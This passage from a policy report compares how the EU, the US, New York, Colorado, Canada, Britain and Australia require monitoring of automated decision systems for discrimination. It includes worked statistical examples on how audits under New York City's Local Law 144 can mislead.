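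The practical argument is reasonable, because a regulator with a few dozen staff cannot investigate every disputed rejection. The legal argument is weaker, because Article 3(49) defines "serious incident", and using the word "serious" to narrow part of its own definition is circular. The draft itself cites OECD definitions under which any violation of human rights is an "AI incident", but only a serious violation is a "serious AI incident". The wording of part (c) is closer to the OECD's definition of an ordinary incident. The Commission's guidance does not bind courts, so a judge could reject its reading.

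The retail chain's case would probably be reportable even under the draft, which gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates based on ethnicity or gender. But the chain's software forwards women less often rather than excluding them, and the draft does not say how large a gap must be to be reportable. Reporting also requires an infringement, and a provider could claim that it cannot know within 15 days whether a court would accept the employer's justification for the gap. The draft also leaves out incidents caused by users' unexpected errors or misuse, so a provider might blame recruiters for relying too heavily on the scores.

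The bigger difficulty is that small employers may never see the scale of the problem. Suppose the provider has 200 customers, and each receives 50 applications from men and 50 from women in a year. The software forwards 20 per cent of the men and 14 per cent of the women, so each employer sees ten men and seven women. Even if the software treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a difference of three or more about half the time, so no employer would have reason to worry. Across all 200 customers, the software forwards 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,400 of 10,000 women. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, and at the men's rate another 600 women would have reached a recruiter.

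Only someone who adds up the employers' figures can discover this. The provider could add them up, but it may not know applicants' sex unless its customers pass on the data. A regulator could too if it received reports of small cases, but the draft would filter those out. Employers must still notify the regulator when they suspect a risk to fundamental rights, whatever the scale, but here none has grounds to suspect one. The final guidance could reduce the problem by telling providers to judge scale across all their customers.

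The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it published a draft on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in its summary *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one.

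### What the regulator can order

Under Article 79, a regulator must check whether an AI system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system puts fundamental rights at risk, even without an incident report. The regulator can demand the provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the system. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

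If the software does not comply, the regulator must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Under the Act, withdrawing software stops further supply, while recalling it takes it out of service for customers who already have it. Withdrawal alone would therefore let the retail chain keep using its copy. If the company does not act, the regulator can restrict or ban the software in its own country. The measure counts as justified unless another country's regulator or the Commission objects within three months.

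A high-risk system can comply with the Act and still put fundamental rights at risk, for example by disadvantaging women. Under Article 82, the regulator can require changes to such a system after consulting the national body responsible for equality.

If the recruitment software runs on a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, and the same company makes both, the 2026 amendments give the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole charge of supervising the provider. The AI Office also receives the provider's incident reports. The retail chain stays under its national regulator. If that regulator suspects the provider, it can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

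### Complaints and equality bodies

A rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 if she has grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. Article 85 sets no minimum scale for complaints, so they could reveal a pattern that no single employer can see. But the authority only has to take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 does not entitle the applicant to a decision on her case.

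She also has to know that software was involved. Article 26 requires the chain to tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, and Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the outcome. The explanation covers only her own case, so she might learn that a gap in her career lowered her score, but not that the software forwarded 300 men and 180 women.

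Equality bodies could find that out. They are national public bodies that promote equal treatment and help people who have suffered discrimination. Article 77 originally let them request documents that companies keep under the AI Act, as long as they informed the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026 they have had to get the documents through that authority, which must, if necessary, ask the provider or employer for them "without undue delay".

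The change adds an intermediary and sets no fixed deadline, so an equality body now depends on how quickly another office works. But the amendments also require the two kinds of authority to help each other, and they extend the power to request documents beyond high-risk systems. According to the introduction to the amendments, equality bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

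If the documents do not settle the matter, particularly because nobody has compared the results for men and women, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. This may be the most useful power in the Act for an equality body without programmers. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. Investigators could, for instance, run a sample of real CVs through the software and count how many from each sex it forwards.

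### What applies in December 2026

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act will now apply from 2 December 2027 to recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Missing standards are a good reason to give providers more time to meet technical requirements, but a weaker reason to postpone an employer's duty to suspend software that seems to discriminate.

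The employer's duties are in Chapter III, so they have clearly been postponed. The postponement does not mention Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 to 87, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a widely used online copy of the provision, still gives that date for incident reporting. On this reading, providers of recruitment software already have to report discrimination.

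Two other provisions make that unlikely. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Article 6, which is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A recruitment system therefore probably cannot be high-risk in law before those rules apply. Under Article 111, the Act applies to companies responsible for high-risk systems launched before the new date only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every recruitment system in use today was launched before that date.

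| Provision | What it covers | Likely position for recruitment software in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 26 and 27 | Employer's duty to monitor and suspend; public bodies' assessments | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Provider's monitoring and incident reports | Formally in force, but probably bind nobody |
| Article 77 | Equality bodies' access to documents | In force, but companies don't yet have to create most of the documents |
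| Article 79 | Regulator's evaluation and orders | In force, but few requirements to check the software against |
| Article 85 | Complaints | In force, but only for breaches of rules that already apply |

A regulator could try to use Article 79 today, because the article covers AI systems in general. But the regulator would have to check the software against the parts of the Act already in force, such as the ban on emotion recognition at work, and a CV-sorting program may break none of them. The provider could also argue that Article 111 exempts it from the procedure.

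Article 111 will exempt some existing systems from the Act's high-risk duties well beyond 2027. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into line, so a benefits office could run a fraud model like Sweden's for more than three and a half years from now without meeting those duties. Private companies have no such deadline. According to the European Union's introduction to the amendments, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A provider could therefore launch recruitment software in November 2027 and still sell it to new employers in 2031 without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same.

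This gives providers a reason to leave bias in place. If the provider redesigns its model so that it stops rejecting women, the change may be significant enough to bring the product under the full set of duties, which a competitor that keeps the same bias would avoid. The Act does not define a significant change in design, so a provider cannot be sure in advance whether a repair would count as one.

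### What equality and data protection law add

The ban on discrimination applies independently of the AI Act. Directive 2006/54/EC, the EU's law on equal treatment of men and women at work, covers selection and recruitment, whether a person or a program rejects the applicant. If an applicant can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Figures of 300 men and 180 women would help her do so, but she is unlikely to have them. In the *Meister* case in 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a court may take into account an employer's refusal to give any information.

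Data protection authorities have stronger powers to obtain information. Under the GDPR they can demand the data and records they need, ban the use of personal data and impose fines, whether or not a system counts as high-risk. The Dutch childcare benefits case was comparatively simple because nationality was one of the model's inputs. The breach is less obvious if a CV model never receives applicants' sex but marks them down for career breaks. The authority would then have to argue that the processing was unfair, which is a vaguer test. It may also end its inquiry without reaching a conclusion, as the Swedish authority did when the Social Insurance Agency withdrew its model.

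Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 set minimum standards for equality bodies, and the second covers equal treatment of men and women at work. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put the directives into national law, and must let equality bodies open inquiries into possible discrimination, get the information needed to establish whether it happened, and take part in court cases. These powers do not depend on the AI Act's timetable. Where a country has put them into effect, an equality body may be able to ask the retail chain for its selection figures without going through the market surveillance authority.

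An equality body still needs some sign of discrimination before it opens an inquiry, and the first people harmed by the software may not suspect anything. None of these older laws expressly requires the chain to compare how often men and women pass, so the chain could hold the figures for years without anyone comparing them.

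## What do the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia require of systems in use?

None of these countries has a general rule that an organisation must stop using a decision system once it finds that the system discriminates. New York twice enacted such a rule for public bodies and repealed it both times before it took effect. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but enforcement usually depends on someone bringing a case.

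| Regime | Who must monitor, and how often | What a finding of discrimination requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | The agency, periodically and "where feasible" | "Appropriate mitigations" | The agency's own chief AI officer, who reports to the White House budget office |
| New York public bodies | No duty to monitor | Nothing beyond discrimination law | Courts and civil rights agencies |
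| Colorado, from January 2027 | No duty to monitor | Nothing beyond discrimination law | State attorney general, for the new duties |
| Canadian federal departments | The department, on a schedule it sets | No specific step | Treasury Board |
| British public bodies | The public body, under a continuing duty with no set interval | Proper consideration of the effect, and an end to anything unlawful | Courts and the equality regulator |
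| Australia | No general duty to monitor | Nothing beyond discrimination law | Courts, after a complaint to the human rights commission |

### High-impact AI in American federal agencies

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which OMB, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to things like jobs, credit and government services. The memo presumes that AI used to detect benefit fraud, screen job applicants or predict reoffending is high-impact. A system can be high-impact even if an official checks its output.

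Before launch, the agency must test the system and write an impact assessment, which a colleague who had no part in developing the system reviews. Once the system is in use, the agency must test and review it periodically, "where feasible", for problems that include possible breaches of civil rights law. The memo doesn't specify how often to do this or what to measure, so one agency could compare flag rates by race every month and another could have an official read a few dozen cases once a year.

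An agency that finds discrimination must "implement appropriate mitigations", but it has to discontinue a high-impact system only if the system lacks the required safeguards. It can therefore keep using a system with a large racial gap while it works on the problem, even though it would have to stop using a fair system that had no impact assessment.

The Biden administration's 2024 memo was stricter on this point. It told agencies to monitor AI that affects people's rights for discrimination, and to stop using it if they could not reduce the discrimination enough. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the new memo kept the testing, impact assessments and monitoring, but merged the separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety.

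Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from most of the rules.

### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for its 90 high-impact systems in use and withdrew four others. NASA also reported that it had complied, but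 its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was unfinished.

The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation neither replied nor published an update. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But agencies had a year's notice, and similar rules had existed since March 2024.

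Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in the inventory for 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally of the same data, found that agencies had established monitoring for 40 of them, were working on it for 87, and gave no answer for the other 318. These figures make compliance look worse than it was, because the tally seems to include systems that agencies had not started using. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 but had only 90 in use. The tally also relies on agencies' own reports, so an agency that reported monitoring may be doing very little.

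An agency can also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a system is not high-impact. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had reclassified two Microsoft office assistants and the Environmental Protection Agency a records management system. Those changes look reasonable, since such software does not normally make decisions about members of the public.

Hiring systems are less clearly covered. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). Suppose a model ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. The recruiter makes the final choice, but the model has in effect rejected 1,950 people. If the agency decides that the ranking only "supports" the recruiter, M-25-21 does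 not require anyone to monitor it.

The Department of Homeland Security has gone further by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its new internal policy, including the ban on certain uses of AI. The policy took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, who objects that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. The policy does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide rules, so M-25-21's conditions should still apply to waivers of the safeguards it requires, though not necessarily to waivers of a ban that exists only in the department's policy. The department also removed or edited earlier language about promoting equity.

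### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Monitoring achieves less if the government will not act on an unjustified gap between groups. In April 2024, the US government still intended to act on such gaps. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, declared that existing discrimination law applied to automated systems and referred employers to EEOC guidance on how hiring software could have a disparate impact.

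President Trump reversed that policy on 23 April 2025 with Executive Order 14281. The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows, and directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. As part of the same change in policy, the EEOC has moved to drop the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule.

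The president cannot repeal a statute, so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer under Title VII, the federal law on discrimination at work, which expressly covers disparate impact. Title VI gives people less protection. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact rules, which left enforcement to federal agencies. Suppose a police force funded by the Justice Department uses a crime forecast that sends far more patrols to Black neighbourhoods without good reason. Residents now have to prove under Title VI that the force intended to discriminate.

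Supporters of the order argue that disparate-impact law comes close to presuming discrimination whenever results are unequal, even when nobody meant to discriminate. Employers may then take race into account to avoid being sued, which is itself discrimination. New Haven did this when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and it feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the city had unlawfully discriminated against the firefighters who had done well.

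Opponents reply that the law does not require equal results. An employer can keep a test needed for the job, unless it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. They also point out that intent is a poor test for software. The American health-care algorithm passed over sick Black patients because it predicted cost, and there is no sign that its developers wanted that outcome. A law against only intentional discrimination would probably not cover it.

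Opponents have the better argument on monitoring. Replacing cost with a measure of illness would have helped sick patients of every race, without giving anyone points for being Black. The New Haven case is a good reason to restrict how organisations correct a gap, but not a reason to stop checking whether the gap is justified.

### New York's duty to stop

New York's first attempt was in the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act (LOADinG Act), which the governor signed in December 2024. The text is still on the New York State Senate's *Impact assessments* page. State agencies would have had to test their systems for discrimination before using them, at least every two years afterwards, and before any material change. If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency would have had to stop using the system and any information it had produced,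 such as a list of fraud suspects.

Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* reports that the legislature repealed these provisions in February 2025, ten months before they were due to take effect, and that in December 2025 the governor signed a second act restoring them and extending them to cities, counties and schools. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) contains almost the same duty to stop, and would also have required agencies to publish their assessments. This version was due to take effect a year later, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) repealed it. According to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08831* (2026), the repeal became law on 13 February 2026.

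New York agencies therefore have no duty under this legislation to test systems for bias or to stop using those they find to be biased. Every year, state agencies must publish a list of the software they use for employment decisions, and local bodies must do so "to the extent feasible". The state also keeps an inventory of AI systems. A separate law requires the hiring audits in New York City.

The public record contains little explanation for the repeals because the governor and legislative leaders negotiated them in private. The sponsor's memo for the first repeal called some of the original provisions unnecessarily burdensome. Meanwhile, the legislature kept and extended rules that stop public employers from using AI to replace staff. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants government to use more AI, concludes that the law's focus shifted from accountability to protecting jobs.

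The duty to stop also had problems, because the act did not define "biased outcomes" or set a threshold. If a system flagged 10.5 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another, a strict reader could have called that bias and shut the system down. The COMPAS dispute showed that nearly every system fails at least one measure of fairness when groups have different base rates. Because each agency was responsible for its own assessment, one that wanted to keep its system could have chosen a measure that the system passed. A better rule would have specified the measure, the largest gap allowed and who checks the result.

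### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Unlike New York's act, Colorado's 2024 act would have covered private companies. Deployers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, write impact assessments and review each system every year. A company that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general. The legislature postponed the act, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

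Colorado's new law covers software that materially influences important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. A bank that uses such software to decide on loans must tell applicants beforehand. If the software leads the bank to refuse a loan, the bank must explain the software's role and give the applicant a chance to correct her data and have a person reconsider the decision. The law also requires companies to keep records. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the software's developer must give the bank instructions for monitoring and human review. But the law does not require the bank to compare approval rates by race, or to tell the attorney general if it does so and finds discrimination.

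In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy campaign group EPIC objects that the legislature removed the parts of the act that would have made companies look for problems, that many industries are exempt, and that individuals cannot sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it. If a company's violation was neither knowing nor repeated, and the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, the company gets a chance to fix it before enforcement.

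When Polis signed the original act in 2024, he worried about the cost of compliance for companies developing AI and objected that the act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that parts of the act violated free speech and equal protection under the US Constitution, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. Supporters of the new law can also point out that discrimination is still illegal. SB 26-189 states that developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault.

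Compliance costs are a serious concern for a small firm that buys one piece of hiring software, but the legislature could have exempted small firms or simplified the assessment instead of removing it for everyone. Human review cannot replace the assessment, because a reviewer sees one applicant at a time, so cannot see a gap between groups.

The new law also excludes technology used to prevent fraud. A model like Sweden's, which chose parents for investigation, might therefore fall outside it, even though the law covers decisions about public benefits.

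### Canada's impact levels

Canada requires its federal departments to monitor outcomes, and has done so for longer than most governments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. Before using one, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. The table shows how the main requirements increase with each level in the April 2023 version of the directive.

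| Level | Expected impact | Outside experts who must review the system | Human involvement | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | Not required | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one | Not required | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one | A person makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
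| IV | Very high and irreversible | At least two | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The reviewers are not always independent of the government, because the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows experts from federal institutions and outside contractors. It does, though, recommend involving people from affected groups for levels II to IV. The main weakness is that the review takes place before launch, so reviewers cannot know how the system treats real applicants.

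After launch, the department must monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis" and update its impact assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The directive lets the department set the schedule. Departments are expected to reduce negative outcomes when they encounter them, but the directive contains no instruction to suspend a system that discriminates, notify anyone or compensate the people affected.

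Departments that buy proprietary software must keep the right to test every version of it and to let outsiders audit it. An investigator can then examine the version that made a disputed decision, even if the supplier has since replaced it.

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government management, can impose consequences on departments that ignore the directive, but it can do little about failures it never hears of. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that, before each system launches, a senior official sign and submit a summary of how it is fair and complies with the directive. That would make an official responsible, but again only before the system is in use.

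The directive does not apply to businesses. A bill to regulate high-impact AI in the private sector lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament suspended. People who suffer discrimination by a federal department, a bank or another federally regulated company can complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which can refer the case to a tribunal.

### Britain's continuing duty and the Bridges judgment

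Britain has no specific law on decision systems, but the public sector equality duty covers public bodies' use of them. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, a public body must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality in everything it does. The courts have held that this duty is continuing and that a public body cannot delegate it. A council that considered equality when it bought a fraud model must therefore keep considering it for as long as it uses the model.

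The Court of Appeal applied this to software in *Bridges*. South Wales Police had been scanning faces in public places since 2017 and comparing them with watchlists. Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the practice after the police used it near him while he was shopping and again at a protest. In August 2020 the court ruled that the scanning was unlawful because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, the data protection assessment was inadequate, and the force had breached the equality duty.

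The court held that the police had breached their duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, either by testing it themselves or by having someone independent do so. It did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, which it considered commercially sensitive. The judges understood this reason but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty.

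The police also relied on an officer's review of the system's matches, which had found no sign of bias. The court considered this evidence incomplete because the force deleted the data of everyone the system did not match, so it did not know the race or sex of all the people scanned. Suppose the system scans 9,000 white people and 1,000 Black people, and wrongly matches ten people from each group. The error rate is nine times as high for Black people, but the list of matches shows equal numbers. The court also found that having an officer check each match before acting was not enough, because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

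*Bridges* gives British public bodies a strong reason to test their systems, but the duty concerns how they make decisions and does not dictate the result. A benefits office that finds a gap between groups, considers it carefully and has a good justification can keep using the system. Without a good justification, the gap may be unlawful indirect discrimination. The law does not specify how often to test, which measure to use or how large a gap requires action, so an office may not learn that it has done too little until it loses in court.

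Enforcement depends largely on people like Bridges bringing cases. Anyone affected can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, but they need to know about the system and generally have to apply within three months. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can assess whether a public body is complying and, if not, order it to comply. Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully but not a permanent ban, and British police still use live facial recognition.

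The equality duty does not apply to private employers and lenders unless they carry out public functions. They must not discriminate, but they have no comparable duty to check whether their systems do. A rejected applicant has to bring her own claim, usually without access to the figures for other applicants.

In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, called the law "patchy and confused" in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee heard evidence of AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and of AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without good reason. Many regulators deal with some of these harms, but no single body coordinates their work. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, strong penalties and a ban on the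 most dangerous uses.

It also complained that technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. *Bridges* supports this criticism, because the police were responsible for checking the software for bias, but the manufacturer held the training data and had no duty under the Equality Act to share them. The government had two months to respond to the committee and does not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026.

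### Australia after Robodebt

Australia is still deciding how to regulate automated decisions, although it had one of the worst failures. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the government used averaged income to accuse welfare recipients of having been overpaid. The government divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year, then compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight.

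The calculation fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming benefits, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly declaring no income. She earned A$13,000 over the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system counts A$500 as undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits, and calculates a debt. She then has to find old payslips to prove that she owes nothing.

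In 2017 members of a tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling that averaged income could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a court in public, but the government did not appeal and kept the scheme running. It conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In July 2023 a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, condemned the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

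Robodebt's central problem was that the debts had no legal basis, whoever received them. No court found that the scheme discriminated, but it shows why the definition of a regulated system matters. Robodebt applied a rule that officials had written and did not learn from data. America's M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow human-defined rules, but Canada's directive covers them, so a Canadian department would have to assess and monitor a similar scheme.

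The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and suggested giving a public body the power to monitor and audit them. Three years later, in July 2026, the federal government moved to regulate such decisions, with the Attorney-General leading the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. No general duty to monitor systems for discrimination is yet in force.

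For now, Australians rely mainly on complaints. The Australian Human Rights Commission tries to settle discrimination complaints, and if that fails, the person who complained can go to court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate federal agencies but can only make recommendations. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act is due to require federal agencies and larger businesses to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. This will help people find out that a system exists, but organisations will not have to disclose how it treats different groups.

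## Do compulsory scheduled audits work?

Compulsory scheduled audits work only in part. In New York City, a compulsory yearly audit of hiring software has produced figures that employers would probably not have published otherwise. But few employers publish an audit, the figures often leave out many applicants, and nobody has to act on a bad result. Government auditors who choose which systems to examine can learn more about each one, but they examine far fewer systems.

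### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to assess people for jobs or promotion, but only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this condition narrowly, so that the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

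An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The law does not require checks for discrimination by age or disability.

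The employer must publish a summary on its website that gives the data source, the number of people in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the results. The department's rule includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 75 per cent of Hispanic men and 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, yet the employer could keep using the tool under Local Law 144. Such a result could still be evidence of unlawful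 discrimination, but DCWP passes discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The law relies on publicity instead. The idea, as *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it, is that job seekers can avoid employers whose tools look biased, which gives employers and software vendors a reason to choose fairer ones. This can work only if job seekers can find the audits and the figures in them are meaningful.

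### What the published audits show

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, as some reports covered several tools or jobs. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated assessment.

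In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each breakdown of a tool's results as a separate set, 23 per cent of the sets contained a ratio below 0.8. In 41 per cent of the sets with a low ratio, the rate for a non-White group was less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

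The figure of 53 per cent sounds worse than it is. Wright and colleagues had earlier collected 386 impact ratios from a smaller set of reports, and 96 per cent of them were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, the probability that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.96^{20} \approx 0.56$$

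Small groups also produce low ratios by chance. In another hypothetical audit in DCWP's rule, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This removes some of these chance results, but it also means that many audits report no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

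A low ratio in a published audit is therefore a reason to look more closely, but Local Law 144 does not require anyone to do so.

### How unknown applicants can turn a pass into a fail

In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half. The required calculations leave these applicants out.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. Suppose *n* people are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and the group of *x* other applicants is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

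$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the rate for the most selected group gives the range of possible impact ratios.

DCWP's own example shows the effect. The tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. According to a note under the tables, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The table below assumes that race is missing for all 250 and keeps the selection rate for White applicants unchanged.

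| Assumption about the 250 unknown applicants | Black applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 390 | 170 | 0.84 |
| 22 are Black, all rejected | 412 | 170 | 0.798 |
| 38 are Black, all rejected | 428 | 170 | 0.77 |
| All are Black, all rejected | 640 | 170 | 0.51 |
| All are Black, all selected | 640 | 420 | 1.27 |

The ratio would fall below 0.8 if only 22 of the 250 applicants of unknown race were Black and rejected. The last two rows are extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. The figure of 38 is more realistic, because it assumes that Black people make up the same share of applicants whose race is unknown as of those whose race is known, about 15 per cent. In that case, the ratio falls below 0.8 only if the tool selected six or fewer of the 38 (at most about 16 per cent), compared with 44 per cent of the applicants known to be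 Black. The published ratio in this example is therefore probably about right, but such a ratio is much less trustworthy when the race of most applicants is unknown.

In the real audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70 per cent of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. That share fell to 28 per cent when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as known ones.

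Auditors could narrow the range with little extra work by reporting how many applicants with unknown demographics the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If it selected 120 of the 250 in DCWP's example, at most 130 rejected Black applicants could be missing from the figures, and the range would shrink from 0.51–1.27 to 0.63–1.10. The law doesn't require auditors to report this number, and DCWP forbids them to infer missing race data from names and addresses.

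### Whose data, and which cut-off?

Even an audit with complete records may reveal little about the employer that posts it. An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each assess 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Nine select 300 men and 300 women each, while the tenth selects 300 men and 150 women. The tenth employer's own impact ratio is 0.5, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 0.95, which comes from selecting 2,850 of 10,000 women and 3,000 of 10,000 men.

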